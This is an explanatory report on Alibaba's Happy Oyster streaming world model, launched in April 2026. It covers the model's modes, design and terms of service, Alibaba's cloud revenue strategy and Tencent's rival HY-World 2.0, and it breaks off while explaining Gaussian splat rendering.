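# Alibaba's Happy Oyster and the market for game and film content, April to December 2026

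## World models and the two companies before April 2026

Happy Oyster is an AI system from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, that generates video of an imagined scene while the user steers it. Alibaba announced it on 16 April 2026 as a tool for making films, interactive drama and early versions of games. It is a world model, a type of AI that predicts how a scene changes over time and in response to the user's actions. Alibaba's games business is small next to that of Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat and is China's largest games publisher. In *Alibaba moves onto Tencent’s turf with new AI model for 3D video*, the Bloomberg reporter Luz Ding (2026) presented the launch as a challenge to Tencent.

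How far Alibaba and Tencent compete depends on what each sells. Tencent earns its games revenue from players, while Alibaba offers Happy Oyster to people who make films and games. Alibaba's reasons for offering it in the spring of 2026 had at least as much to do with its cloud business as with Tencent.

### A clip, a stream and a file

A text-to-video model turns a written prompt into a finished clip, usually a few seconds long. Most of these models generate all the frames together, starting from random noise and removing it over many passes. This lets the last frame influence the first, which keeps motion coherent. However, the user cannot steer the clip while it is being generated, because the frames are not watchable until the final passes. A director who wants the camera lower has to change the prompt and generate another clip, which may also change other details, such as the colour of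 an actor's coat.

A streaming world model generates video in short stretches. It predicts each stretch from the frames it has just produced and the user's latest input, such as a key press or a typed instruction, then shows it and predicts the next. The user can therefore turn the camera or send a character through a door while the video runs, without requesting a new clip. The model must keep pace with playback, which at 24 frames a second leaves about 42 milliseconds per frame. Small errors also accumulate, because each stretch builds on the one before. Many of these models keep no map of the scene and rely on a record of recent frames, so a shop sign that leaves the picture may return with different lettering.

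A 3D asset generator turns a prompt or photograph into a 3D asset, a file that describes the shape of an object or place, typically as a mesh of small triangles with images wrapped around it for colour and texture. A developer can open the file, delete a chimney or widen a doorway, and load the result into a game engine, the software that runs a game's rules, physics and graphics (Unity and Unreal are the best known). The engine then has exact coordinates for every wall, so a bullet always stops at the wall for every player. In a streamed world, the wall exists only as part of the picture. The model will probably show the bullet stopping, because bullets stop at walls in the video it learned from, but no code enforces this, and a designer can't select the wall and move it.

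The two products also have different costs. A generator uses computing power once to make an asset, which then runs on the player's own phone or console. A streamed world uses chips in a data centre for as long as somebody is looking at it. This is a continuing expense for a games studio and a continuing source of income for a company that rents out computing, as Alibaba does.

Journalists use "world model" for quite different kinds of product. Ding described the term as AI that aims to recreate the physics and spatial properties of the real world, as a basis for 3D content and for training robots and self-driving cars. Ding's other examples were Tencent's Hunyuan3D series, which makes 3D assets, and Google's Genie, which streams video that a user can move through.

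### Tencent's games and the market around them

Tencent earned RMB164.2 billion in revenue from games in China in 2025, up 18% from 2024, and RMB77.4 billion from games abroad, up 33%, according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Games therefore brought in RMB241.6 billion, just under a third of the company's total revenue of RMB751.8 billion. Cheng (2026), in *Tencent says AI will reshape games*, converted the domestic figure to $23.8 billion and the international one to $11.2 billion.

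The domestic growth came from Delta Force, a recent shooter, and from older titles such as Honour of Kings and Peacekeeper Elite that Tencent classes as "evergreen". An evergreen game must average more than 5 million daily users on phones, or 2 million on PCs, and bring in over RMB4 billion a year. These games earn money because millions of people keep coming back, often to play with friends. A tool that makes it cheaper to prototype a new game does not directly take those players away.

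The usual reference for the whole market is the yearly report of the China Audio-Video and Digital Publishing Association, the industry body. China Daily (2025) gave the report's total for domestic sales in 2025 as 350.79 billion yuan ($49.8 billion), up 7.68%, of which games developed in China brought in 291.1 billion yuan. The number of players grew by only 1.35%, to 683 million, a figure also reported in Xinhua's *China's domestic game market achieves over 350-bln-yuan sales revenue in 2025* (2025). Most of the growth in sales therefore came from higher spending per player, which averaged a little over 500 yuan for the year. Games developed in China earned another $20.5 billion abroad, up about 10%, according to Meridian Play's English edition of the report (2026).

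Tencent's domestic games revenue equals about 47% of the association's total for the home market. That share is rough, because the association estimates sales across the industry while Tencent reports its own revenue under accounting rules, but it gives a fair idea of how much revenue "Tencent's turf" represents.

In its results, Tencent presents AI mainly as something it uses itself. It wrote that AI had sped up game content production, improved players' experience and made marketing more efficient. It also described its HY (Hunyuan) models as industry leaders in 3D, text-to-image generation and world modelling, but gave no figures to support this. The revenue tables do not list any of these models separately. Sales of such tools to other companies would normally count as cloud revenue, which Tencent reports under FinTech and Business Services, together with payments and consumer loans.

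Film and television are a smaller part of the comparison. Tencent owns the streaming service Tencent Video, which it says leads China's long-form video market and gained subscribers in 2025. A product for film makers could therefore also affect Tencent's streaming business, if it were used to make programmes for Tencent Video or its rivals.

### What Alibaba already owned

One of those rivals belongs to Alibaba. Before Happy Oyster, Alibaba already had a streaming site, Youku; a listed film and ticketing company, Damai Entertainment, which was called Alibaba Pictures until 2025; and a games studio, Lingxi Games, best known for the strategy game Three Kingdoms Tactics. Youku and Damai belong to a division that Alibaba renamed Hujing Digital Media and Entertainment Group in 2025.

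None of these businesses was large enough to have its own line in Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026). Hujing and Lingxi are included in a segment called "All others", along with a supermarket chain, a logistics company, a map service and the consumer side of Alibaba's AI assistant. The segment's revenue therefore gives only an upper limit on theirs. The table compares the segment's revenue with Tencent's games revenue and Alibaba's cloud revenue for the same three months.

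| Business | Revenue, October to December 2025 | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, games in China | RMB38.2 billion | +15% |
| Tencent, games abroad | RMB21.1 billion | +32% |
| Alibaba, cloud | RMB43.3 billion | +36% |
| Alibaba, "All others" (includes Lingxi and Hujing) | RMB67.3 billion | −25% |

Alibaba says that most of the revenue in "All others" comes from direct retail sales and logistics. Everything else in the segment, including games and film, must therefore have brought in less than RMB34 billion in the quarter, compared with RMB59.3 billion for Tencent's games alone. The true gap is surely much wider, because that remainder includes several businesses besides Lingxi and Hujing. The segment's 25% fall came mainly from the sale of two retail chains, Sun Art and Intime, so it is little evidence of how Lingxi or Hujing performed.

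Alibaba had in-house customers for a tool like Happy Oyster and a place to show what they made with it, but it had nothing on the scale of Tencent's player base. Its strength was its cloud business, which took in more that quarter than Tencent's games in China did and was growing more than twice as fast.

### Alibaba Token Hub

That growth mattered more because the rest of the company did poorly that winter. In the December quarter Alibaba's revenue rose 2%, while its income from operations fell 74% and its free cash flow fell 71%. Alibaba had spent most of the money on quick commerce, the delivery of meals and groceries within the hour, and some on technology. The loss in its "All others" segment (before interest, tax and amortisation) tripled to RMB9.8 billion, which the company attributed mainly to technology spending. Cloud was the exception, and its sales of AI-related products more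 than doubled year on year for the tenth quarter in a row.

Alibaba had been slow to make money from its models. It had concentrated on computing infrastructure and open-source models, which anyone can download, and had counted on profits to follow as use of the models grew, according to the summary of Caixin's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026). The spread of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, exposed weaknesses in this plan. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model trailed start-ups' models at programming, and its AI teams did not share computing resources, so only about half of the capacity was used over the Lunar New Year holiday.

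On 16 March 2026 the company put the teams together in a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, or ATH. Tokens are the small units in which AI models read and write, and in which sellers of AI usually bill for it. "I will lead ATH directly," the group's chief executive, Eddie Wu, wrote in a memo that Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026) quoted. ATH joined five units, whose tasks PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* took from the company's press release:

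- Tongyi Laboratory builds the foundation models, the large general models on which other products rest.
- The MaaS business line builds the technical infrastructure for selling them. MaaS stands for "model as a service": the customer pays to use a model that runs on Alibaba's computers.
- The Qwen unit makes a personal assistant for consumers.
- The Wukong unit, new at the time, makes a work platform for companies.
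- The AI Innovation unit tries out new applications.

The last of these had the vaguest brief, and it is the unit that made Happy Oyster.

On a call with investors three days later, an analyst from Bernstein asked Wu what the new structure would change. According to VectorShift's transcript, Wu replied that earlier models had learned largely from static data, but that in the age of agents a model improves through close contact with the applications built on it and their customers. MaaS was to link models with applications, serving Alibaba's own products and any number of outside ones. Asked to rank his priorities, Wu put the most capable models first, since only those would draw customers to the service. He was thinking chiefly of office work and programming, but the same reasoning would apply to a video tool, whose maker learns what film and game studios need only once some of them are using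 it.

### The hundred-billion-dollar target

On the 19 March call, Wu also set the target that later coverage of Happy Oyster kept repeating. Alibaba aims to surpass $100 billion in "combined cloud and AI external revenue, including MaaS" over the next five years, according to the VectorShift transcript. The target is in US dollars, the currency used in both the analyst's Chinese question and Wu's answer, although the interpreter at one point said renminbi.

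"External" means sales to customers outside the group, so payments from Alibaba's own e-commerce sites and apps, which use Alibaba Cloud heavily, do not count. The target also excludes sales of goods, games and film tickets. An outside studio's payments for access to Happy Oyster through Alibaba's cloud would count, but players' spending on a hit game that Lingxi designed with Happy Oyster would not.

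Observers took the $100 billion to be a yearly figure, though Wu did not say so outright. Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 36% as AI Strategy Pays Off* (2026) called it an annual revenue target. When a CITIC Securities analyst asked what yearly growth rate it implied up to 2031, Wu suggested using a calculator and warned that growth would not follow a straight line, an answer that makes sense only if the figure is yearly.

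The "fivefold" increase usually cited with the target comes from others, not Wu. Ding wrote of "quintupling" cloud and AI revenue, and Morningstar calculated growth of more than 40% a year to 690 billion yuan, which is slightly more than fivefold over five years. The multiple depends on the starting point. Wu said on the call that external cloud revenue had passed RMB100 billion in the first eleven months of the financial year. At that pace, external revenue for the full year would be about $15.6 billion, and the target is more than six times that. The target is about four times total cloud revenue for the December quarter, annualised and including the group's internal purchases. Fivefold is a fair middle figure, and the goal is steep on any of these bases.

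Wu expected the growth to come from three sources. The first was MaaS, which Wu expected to become the cloud division's largest product. The second was large companies that want to train and run models on their own systems, either for security or because their needs are unusual. The third was ordinary cloud computing, because agents need processors, databases and storage just as human engineers do. Wu's reasoning was that companies have traditionally spent around 5% of their revenue on information technology, but increasingly treat tokens as a cost of production or research, where budgets are much larger. Wu did not name film or games as a source of growth, though the argument fits them, since a studio that pays for generated scenes is paying for production.

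Alibaba (2026) repeated the goal in May in almost the same words and added that it had set up ATH to sharpen its focus on MaaS. Judged by that purpose, Happy Oyster's success depends on getting outside customers to pay for computing, not on winning players from Tencent.

### HappyHorse

Before Happy Oyster, the AI Innovation unit had shown the public one other product, a text-to-video model called HappyHorse-1.0. The model was still anonymous when it topped a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, on 7 April 2026. Zhitong Finance's *Alibaba's ATH business group launches open-world model product HappyOyster* (2026) reports the model's score as 1,333.

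The ranking is based on blind votes. Visitors to the site choose the better of two videos that different models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, as Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* explains. The votes determine each model's Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Because the votes are blind, HappyHorse's anonymity gave it no advantage with voters, but it did bring a good deal of publicity. Investors in China spent days guessing who had made the model, many of them settled on Alibaba, and the company's shares rose by as much as 8% on 8 April, according to Ding's *Alibaba claims viral Happy Horse AI model in latest breakthrough*.

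Alibaba confirmed the guess on Friday, 10 April. "HappyHorse is still in the stable," the team wrote on X, in a post that ForkLog's *Alibaba’s Happy Horse Tops Video Generator Rankings* (2026) reproduced. The team also warned that it had no official website yet and that anything people had seen online was not its own.

Ding reported that HappyHorse had pushed Seedance 2.0, the much-praised model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, into second place, and that Alibaba's earlier video models, sold under the name Wan, stood some twenty places further down. That ranking was for silent video. With sound, HappyHorse and Seedance tied, according to the summary of Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026). The pattern held as more votes came in. A version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from around the end of May listed HappyHorse at 1,357 and Seedance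 at 1,273 without sound, and both at 1,211 with sound. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 84 points means winning about 62 comparisons in 100.

Seedance ranked above HappyHorse on arena.ai, a second site that ranks models by blind vote. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, gave preliminary text-to-video scores of 1,460 for Seedance and 1,444 for HappyHorse. A gap that small means voters preferred the two models almost equally often. The safest reading is that HappyHorse was one of the two best text-to-video models in the world that month, with a real lead in silent clips.

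This was a strong start for a unit less than a month old in its current form, though its people were experienced. Sources told Yicai (2026) that the project was led by Zhang Di, a former vice president of Kuaishou, the short-video company behind the rival model Kling. The episode also revealed that two Alibaba teams, this unit and Tongyi Laboratory, which develops Wan, were working on much the same thing. Ding noted that the company had not mentioned this before.

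The votes are weaker evidence of the ability to build a world model, because people judged finished clips and could not turn the camera or change the plot halfway through. A team that makes excellent clips may still struggle to generate video as fast as it plays, or to keep a street the same when the user walks back along it. However, Lv and Chen report in *China's Alibaba Token Hub Is Behind Mysterious New AI Video Model HappyHorse* that ATH's statement of 10 April described HappyHorse as part of a plan to explore new forms of interaction and promised more products. In the same article, Xie Siyuan, an investor at Shanghai Yijing Capital, named video that users can change in real time as the next thing to watch. Happy Oyster appeared six days after ATH's statement.

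Ding described video as one of the few reliable sources of income for AI developers. Caixin put Kling's annualized revenue at $240 million. OpenAI was leaving the market, having announced that it would close the app and website of its video model, Sora, on 26 April.

Alibaba moved towards paid access in steps. On 10 April HappyHorse was in internal testing, and the company promised an API, which lets other companies' software use the model, in "the near future". Press reports then named 30 April. Alibaba gave its actual plan on 20 April. CnTechPost's *Alibaba to open AI video model HappyHorse for testing on Apr 27* (2026) reported that invited business customers could test the API from 27 April on Bailian, the cloud platform that Alibaba calls Model Studio in English, and that general sale would follow in May. Alibaba sells its MaaS services through Bailian, so HappyHorse's sales there would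 count towards Wu's revenue target. Happy Oyster had been released four days before this announcement, also to a limited group of testers.

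## What Alibaba announced on 16 April 2026

Alibaba announced Happy Oyster in fewer than 400 words, calling it "a pioneering open-ended world model product", and opened it to a limited group of early users the same day. According to BestHub's *HappyOyster*, a guide to the test version, the name refers to Shakespeare's line about the world being one's oyster. Alibaba did not promise a finished film or game in the announcement, although some of the press soon did.

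### The three uses

Alibaba said Happy Oyster was best suited to real-time film making, interactive drama and game concept prototyping. It did not describe how a studio would use the model for any of these, but the features it listed make the likely routine fairly clear.

A film director could use Happy Oyster to try out a scene. The director might type a description of a railway platform at night, or upload a sketch of one, and then give instructions while the video runs, such as to lower the camera, have the guard turn round or start the rain. Happy Oyster produces a continuous video of up to three minutes. Film makers usually plan scenes with storyboards, which are drawn panels of the main shots, or with rough animation. Happy Oyster fits that stage, and Outlook Business' *What Is Alibaba’s Happy Oyster AI* included quick storyboarding among the uses that Alibaba gave. Happy Oyster's 720p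 picture also suits planning better than finished work. A 720p frame has 1,280 by 720 pixels, less than half as many as full HD and a ninth as many as 4K. BestHub considered this too low for commercial work in high definition, but it is enough to judge where to place a camera.

In interactive drama, viewers' choices change the story. Producers have usually filmed every branch of the plot in advance, so each extra choice adds to the cost. With Happy Oyster, a writer could start twice from the same image, type a different turn of events each time and keep both videos. A more ambitious service would generate the scene separately for each viewer, who would type or speak instructions while watching. Outlook Business described the use as short series in which viewer choices shape the outcome, which could mean either approach. In April only the first was practical for an outside producer, because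 Alibaba had published no way to build the model into another company's app.

A game designer would start from a written description or a piece of concept art, the paintings studios use to settle a game's look. The designer would then use game controls to take a short walk through the scene before anyone has built it. This could be valuable because building game worlds by hand takes a great deal of labour, as *AlayaWorld* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes in presenting another model for playable video worlds. However, designers also make prototypes with plain grey boxes in place of scenery, to test whether the jumping or shooting is fun. These prototypes depend on exact rules, which Happy Oyster does not offer, so it could stand in for the concept art but not for the grey boxes.

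Some press reports claimed much more than Alibaba did. tbreak's *Alibaba's new AI can generate entire games and 3D worlds* (2026), which named Bloomberg as its source for the launch, said Happy Oyster could generate "full-length films" and "complete video games", and suggested that it might also generate gameplay mechanics. Alibaba's own text supports neither of the quoted claims. It describes three minutes of video, enough for a scene, and concept prototyping, which is one of the first steps in making a game.

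The exaggeration probably arose when summaries loosely paraphrased the claim, turning a tool that supports game development into one that develops games. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Unveils 3D World Model Happy Oyster* (2026), published on the day of the launch, makes the milder claim that the model generates 3D environments and interactive videos and supports film and game development.

### Wandering and Directing

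Early users could choose between two modes. In Wandering mode, the user starts with a text description of a world, an image, or both. Happy Oyster turns this into a scene, which the user sees in first person, through a character's eyes, or in third person, usually from behind the character. Outlook Business mentioned only the first-person view, but Alibaba's announcement included both.

The user then moves and turns the camera with what Outlook Business called standard controls, presumably the keys and mouse of a PC game. Each movement becomes part of the input for the next stretch of video. When the user turns past the edge of the original image, the model has to generate things that nobody described, such as the rest of the street. Alibaba wrote that the world "remains coherent" throughout. That would mean the new houses match the old ones in style, scale and light, and the old ones are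 still there when the user turns back, which is much harder to achieve.

Directing mode also starts from a prompt, but the user stays outside the scene. While the video plays, the user can give a new instruction at any moment with text, speech or an image, and the video continues from that point accordingly. Alibaba said the user can change the camera angle, what the characters do and the course of the story. BestHub also mentioned an "event density" setting, which apparently controls how much happens in the scene.

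Users could not switch between the modes, according to BestHub. For example, a designer who had walked through a castle in Wandering mode could not then direct a battle there.

The two modes make different demands on the model. In Wandering, the user constantly sends small commands, such as forward or left, and expects each to take effect at once. In Directing, the user sends occasional instructions, which can ask for almost anything. A half-second delay makes walking feel sluggish in Wandering, but it hardly matters to a user in Directing who has just typed "the guard turns round". Alibaba wrote that the world in Directing mode "responds immediately", but it published no measurement of the delay in either mode.

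Alibaba announced that Directing could produce up to three minutes of continuous video at 720p. The announcement gave no length or resolution for Wandering. Outlook Business reported a limit of one minute at 480p for Wandering, which it attributed to Alibaba, and added that Directing could run at either 480p or 720p.

Later evidence is consistent with that limit. IT之家 reported in *阿里“快乐生蚝”上线，一句话生成可玩世界* (2026) that when version 1.0 reached developers in July, its exploration mode, Adventure, supported more than a minute of movement and interaction. Alibaba is unlikely to have advertised that figure if Wandering had already run for much longer. *Happy Oyster*, the documentation from fal, which sells developers access to AI models, lists a choice of 480p or 720p for Directing and of first or third person for Adventure. The limit is probably correct, but it remains a second-hand report because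 neither source describes the April version directly.

In Wandering's one-minute limit, a person walking at an ordinary pace would cover only about 80 metres of what Outlook Business called an "endlessly expanding world", even if that world has no edge. Wandering's 480p picture also has less than half as many pixels as a 720p one. Alibaba did not explain why Wandering had a shorter time limit and lower resolution than Directing. The need for a quick response is a likely reason, because a smaller picture takes less time to generate.

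### How the model works

Alibaba described the design in two short paragraphs, and press reports added a few details. The company called the architecture "natively multimodal", which normally means that developers train a single model on several kinds of material, such as text, images and video, instead of linking separate models. In a linked system, one model might turn a spoken instruction into text and pass it to a second model, which would make the video without information about the speaker's tone or timing. Alibaba did not describe the parts of its system, so readers can infer little from the phrase about how Happy Oyster handles a particular input.

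The training material included long videos. Alibaba wrote that these allow the model to capture "complex physical state transitions", which are changes from one physical condition to another. For example, a five-second clip of somebody knocking a glass off a table may end as the glass falls, while a longer video also shows the broken pieces and the person who steps around them a minute later. The model needs such examples of how an event continues to affect a scene if it is to generate three minutes of continuous action.

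Training on long videos does not by itself stop small errors from building up in streamed video. In the simplest form of training, a model learns to continue real footage, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. One remedy is to have the model continue its own output during training as well, so that it learns to recover from small errors. Alibaba did not say whether it had done this.

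The company was a little more specific about control, writing that it had built text, navigation actions and image inputs "directly into its foundation". The usual alternative is to take a finished video model and add a part that handles camera movement. That is cheaper, but the original model learned to make video without commands, and the added part may conflict with what it learned. If the main training includes commands, the model can learn what each command does while it learns to make video.

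This kind of training needs videos paired with a record of commands, which ordinary films lack. Developers can record people playing video games, along with every key they press. This gives exact commands, but the footage looks like a game. They can also use software to estimate how the camera moved in ordinary footage and treat that estimate as the command, which is only approximate but lets them use footage that looks real. Alibaba did not say which method it used, which would matter particularly to games companies because they own the rights to the games shown in such recordings.

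Happy Oyster generates video as a stream and generates the sound together with the picture, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Happy Oyster world model for real-time 3D creation* (2026). Many producers of AI video add sound after they have a finished clip. This is difficult with a stream, because nobody knows what will happen next until the user acts. If a director has a character slam a door, the bang has to come with that part of the video. Generating both together also makes it easier to time the sound to the moment the door closes.

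Wallstreetcn reported that Alibaba places Happy Oyster among "world simulators" and contrasts "active simulation" with the passive generation of clips. Alibaba described a model that learned from video how scenes usually develop, not one that calculates motion from equations as a flight simulator does. A model that learned from video can show water running downhill without calculating its flow. Outlook Business's statement that gravity, lighting and motion stay consistent in Directing mode is therefore a claim about how the video looks, and it would be true as long as viewers noticed nothing wrong.

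The announcement left out most of what an engineer would want to know. Alibaba did not disclose the model's size, its frame rate, the computing power needed to generate a minute of video, or the sources of the training videos. It also did not release the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which others would need to run the model on their own computers.

Alibaba also did not publish any test scores. The public had only the company's word for its claims of high fidelity and stability over long periods until outside researchers began publishing measurements in May.

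### Steerable video, 3D assets and games

Headlines often called Happy Oyster a 3D model, and its video looks three-dimensional. When the camera moves sideways, a nearby lamp post should move across the picture faster than a distant tower. A video model can learn this effect from footage because almost every moving shot contains it. The result is a convincing impression of depth, but the user does not get a file that records the lamp post's position.

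Alibaba's announcement mentions no export of 3D files and no connection to a game engine. Even in July, when developers could build on version 1.0, a request to create a world returned only an ID, a status, a title, the name of the mode and a link to an image of the first frame, according to fal. IT之家 reported that users could export a video after a session. None of these is a 3D file, so an artist cannot open the world in a 3D editor and move the objects in it.

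Other developers do make models that produce such files. According to Meta's *Research Update*, Meta's WorldGen generates fully textured scenes of 50 by 50 metres that load into Unity and Unreal without conversion. When Meta described it, WorldGen was still a research project that outside developers could not use. CnTechPost reported that the model Tencent released alongside Happy Oyster also makes 3D assets that game engines can import, but it called both products "3D world generation models".

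A studio could try to turn Happy Oyster's video into a 3D asset itself. Software for this has existed for many years, and surveyors use it on photographs of real buildings. It finds the same points in many frames, works out where the camera was for each frame, and calculates each point's position in space. With generated video, this works only as far as the frames are consistent. If a window is slightly wider when the camera comes back to it, no single building fits all the frames, and the software produces a blurred or broken surface. Even a good result would be one solid shell with doors that do not open, and artists would still have to separate the parts and clean them up.

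A playable game needs more than scenery, whether the scenery is an asset or a stream. *Inside Roblox's Bet on World Models*, a ByteByteGo article about the online games platform, lists three things video models lack: a durable memory of the world, consistent rules, and a reliable way to turn a player's input into the right outcome. It quotes Singh, who speaks for Roblox in the article, on the simplest test: "If the character turns back, is the world still the same?"

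In an ordinary game, code sets the rules for what an action does. It may specify that a red key opens a red door, or that a monster dies after three hits, and the player learns these rules and plans around them. A video model has no code to enforce such rules, just as it has none to make a wall stop a bullet. A designer could write in the prompt that the red door needs the red key, but the model might still sometimes open the door without it.

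A game's state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, for example that the player has 40 coins, the bridge is down and the shopkeeper is angry. A game engine stores these facts as data, often in a small file, and loads them when the player returns. Most of them are not visible on the screen at any one time. A model that continues from recent frames can keep track of a bridge while it is in view, but those frames don't show how many coins are in a closed purse. Alibaba did not describe any way to save such facts or to return to a world where they still hold.

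Repeatable behaviour means that the same action in the same situation has the same result. Players need it to improve, since they can't master a jump whose length varies. Developers need it to reproduce faults so that they can repair them. Video models of this kind usually start from random noise, so two runs from the same prompt differ. A developer can reuse the same noise to get the same video from the same inputs, but two players never press their keys at exactly the same times, and small differences in input can grow into large differences in the scene.

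These needs become stricter when people play together. Ten players in a match of Tencent's Honour of Kings must share one world, with the same towers standing and the same characters alive. A central computer keeps the official record of the match and sends it to every player. A model that streamed a separate video to each player would also have to keep all ten videos consistent. Alibaba announced no feature that lets several users share a world, so Happy Oyster in April was furthest from the kind of game that brings Tencent most of its money.

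The two methods could still be combined. A game engine could keep the rules and the state while a video model drew the picture, so the purse would still hold 40 coins however the model drew it. Alibaba proposed no such product in April. A film scene needs neither hidden state nor exact rules, because the audience only watches the finished scene. Film planning therefore required the least beyond what the model could offer, out of the three uses Alibaba named. Interactive drama came next, since a story with choices has to keep track of a few earlier decisions.

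### Who could use it, and on what terms

In April, Happy Oyster was available only through what Alibaba called "an Early Access program". Alibaba directed users to the product's website, where they could join a waitlist, according to Outlook Business. CnTechPost called this stage a closed beta. Wallstreetcn wrote that only select users had access and that the path to large-scale commercial use "remains to be defined".

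Happy Oyster's *Terms of Service*, whose document number carries the date 14 April 2026, allowed anybody aged 13 or over to apply, though some countries set a higher minimum age. Minors needed a parent or guardian to register for them. Applicants had to declare that they were not under trade sanctions, but they did not have to be a company, work in film or games, or live in China. The operator could accept or refuse an application at its sole discretion, without giving a reason.

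Sleepless Horizon Technology Private Limited, which uses an Alibaba email address, operates Happy Oyster. It generally provides the service from Singapore and stores personal data there, according to the *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect the day before the launch. Singapore law governs the terms. The legal documents suggest a wider audience than Chinese creators, whom BestHub thought Alibaba was putting first. The documents are in English, allow for login through Google, which China blocks, and name the American company Stripe as the payment processor.

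Alibaba had prepared to charge for Happy Oyster but had not published a price. The terms describe several membership tiers, each with monthly credits that normally expire after a month, and direct users to the website for details. Alibaba promises at least 15 days' notice of any increase in subscription prices, and payments are not refundable. Without prices or user numbers, nobody could estimate how much memberships might add to Alibaba's cloud and AI revenue.

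The company had not announced an API for Happy Oyster either. The 30 April date in Zhitong Finance's report on the launch was for HappyHorse. The terms forbade users to interact with the service "in an automated manner", which would have ruled out connecting it to other software without a separate agreement. Each account was for one person only, so a studio's art department could not legitimately share a login.

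The terms neither expressly allowed nor expressly forbade commercial use. They gave users ownership of what they generated, and the operator transferred to them any rights of its own. An owner can normally sell a work, so a film maker could reasonably have concluded that selling a Happy Oyster video was allowed. Other clauses weakened that conclusion. The operator did not guarantee that the videos were free of other people's copyright, and it warned that different users might receive similar or identical results. Users could not remove a watermark or label without permission. They also agreed not to base any "professional, medical, legal, business, or financial decisions" on the output. Read literally, that clause would stop a studio from choosing between two game ideas based on a prototype. The wording looks like standard text for a chatbot, and Alibaba probably did not intend that result.

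For a professional studio, the confidentiality clauses were a bigger obstacle. Users had to confirm that the material they uploaded was not confidential or proprietary, but an unreleased script or the concept art for an unannounced game would normally be both. The operator treated everything users uploaded or generated as non-confidential. Users also gave the operator and its affiliates a permanent, worldwide licence to use, adapt and publish the material without payment, and the operator could train its models on all of it except personal data. The terms allowed material to be kept confidential under a separate contract, which a studio would have had to negotiate first.

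The content rules barred users from creating sexually suggestive material or anything "visually shocking or disturbing", and from using profanity in their prompts. These rules would not have impeded a children's adventure, but they might have impeded a horror film or a realistic war game.

Under another clause, users could not use the service or its videos to develop or improve a product that competed with Happy Oyster or worked in a similar way. A Tencent games studio could in principle have applied for an account and planned a new game with it, but Tencent's AI researchers could not have used the resulting videos to train a rival world model.

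The Happy Oyster terms also left users with little protection if something went wrong. The operator capped its total liability to a user in a year at $100 or the fees the user had paid in the previous six months, whichever was greater. It could also close an account without explanation and end the service without notice. A producer with a crew waiting for the next scene would have had more reason to hesitate over these terms than an artist trying out ideas.

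## Tencent's release of HY-World 2.0 at the same time

Tencent released HY-World 2.0 on 16 April 2026, the day Alibaba announced Happy Oyster. Both are called world models, but HY-World 2.0 makes 3D assets for game engines, while Happy Oyster makes steerable video.

### The timing

Tencent's news seems to have come out first. Zhitong Finance's *Tencent Holdings rose nearly 3% in the morning* (2026) cited the company's post on Weibo, the Chinese social network, during the Hong Kong stock exchange's morning session. The article is stamped 03:44, apparently in UTC, which would be 11:44 in Hong Kong. Wallstreetcn's report on Happy Oyster is stamped 08:09, or 16:09 in Hong Kong. Alibaba may have posted its announcement well before that, so the exact gap is uncertain. Some accounts date HY-World 2.0 to 15 April, probably because it was still that evening in New York when Tencent posted.

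Nothing public shows that either company was responding to the other. Both had prepared their releases in advance. Tencent's technical report, *HY-World 2.0* (HY-World team, 2026), compares the model's results with those of a rival product as it stood on 30 March, more than a week before HappyHorse appeared in the rankings. Alibaba's terms of service for Happy Oyster are dated 14 April. Tencent's announcement contrasted the new model with Google's Genie 3 and its own previous model, according to *Tencent releases and open-sources the Hunyuan 3D World Model 2.0* (Zhitong Finance, 2026).

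Tencent published only part of the model on 16 April and the rest a month later. That would fit a hurried launch, though AI companies often release models in stages. Either company could have moved its date by a day or two after hearing a rumour, but coincidence is the simpler explanation, as both were releasing new AI products quickly that spring.

### Tencent's earlier models

Tencent had been making 3D assets with AI for well over a year. Its Hunyuan3D models generate single objects, such as a chair or a sword. In November 2025 Tencent opened its Hunyuan 3D engine to users worldwide, with 20 free generations a day, and offered businesses an API through Tencent Cloud. It said the openly released versions had been downloaded more than 3 million times over the preceding year. Tencent was already selling AI tools to outside developers through its cloud, as Alibaba hoped to do with Happy Oyster.

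The HY-World series makes whole scenes. In *Tencent's HY-World 2.0 moves AI beyond video into editable 3D worlds*, Lin dates version 1.0 to July 2025 and version 1.5 to December 2025. Version 1.0 built 3D scenes, while version 1.5 streamed video that responded to the user's actions. Version 1.5 is therefore the Tencent product closest to Happy Oyster. Hunyuan-GameCraft, another Tencent model from 2025, also turned keyboard and mouse commands into game-like video. Tencent had thus already published research and working models in this field when Alibaba entered it.

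Tencent returned to 3D scenes with version 2.0. Tencent's *HY-World 2.0* (2026), the model's page for developers, explains why by comparing this approach with video world models. Most of the reasons follow from the model producing a file rather than a video stream. For example, a 3D asset costs less to run once it exists.

Tencent's promise of "zero-error control" is more doubtful, since it describes how a game engine moves a character, not how accurate the generated scene is. The comparison also omits video's main advantage, which is motion. HY-World 2.0 produces a still scene, so a developer has to animate anything that should move, such as smoke from a chimney.

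### Points, splats and meshes

HY-World 2.0 can export a scene in three forms. The simplest is a point cloud, a list of positions in space, each usually with a colour. A dense point cloud of a building looks solid from far away but breaks into dots up close, and a character would fall through the gaps between them.

Gaussian splats fill those gaps. Each splat is a soft-edged blob with a position, a size in three directions, a rotation, a colour and an opacity between 0 and 1. A long flat splat can cover part of a plank, and a tiny round one can represent a berry. A scene contains a million or more splats.

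To draw one pixel, the computer goes through the splats that cover it from front to back. If their colours are c₁, c₂, c₃ and their opacities σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, the pixel's colour is

c₁σ₁ + c₂σ₂(1 − σ₁) + c₃σ₃(1 − σ₁)(1 − σ₂) + …

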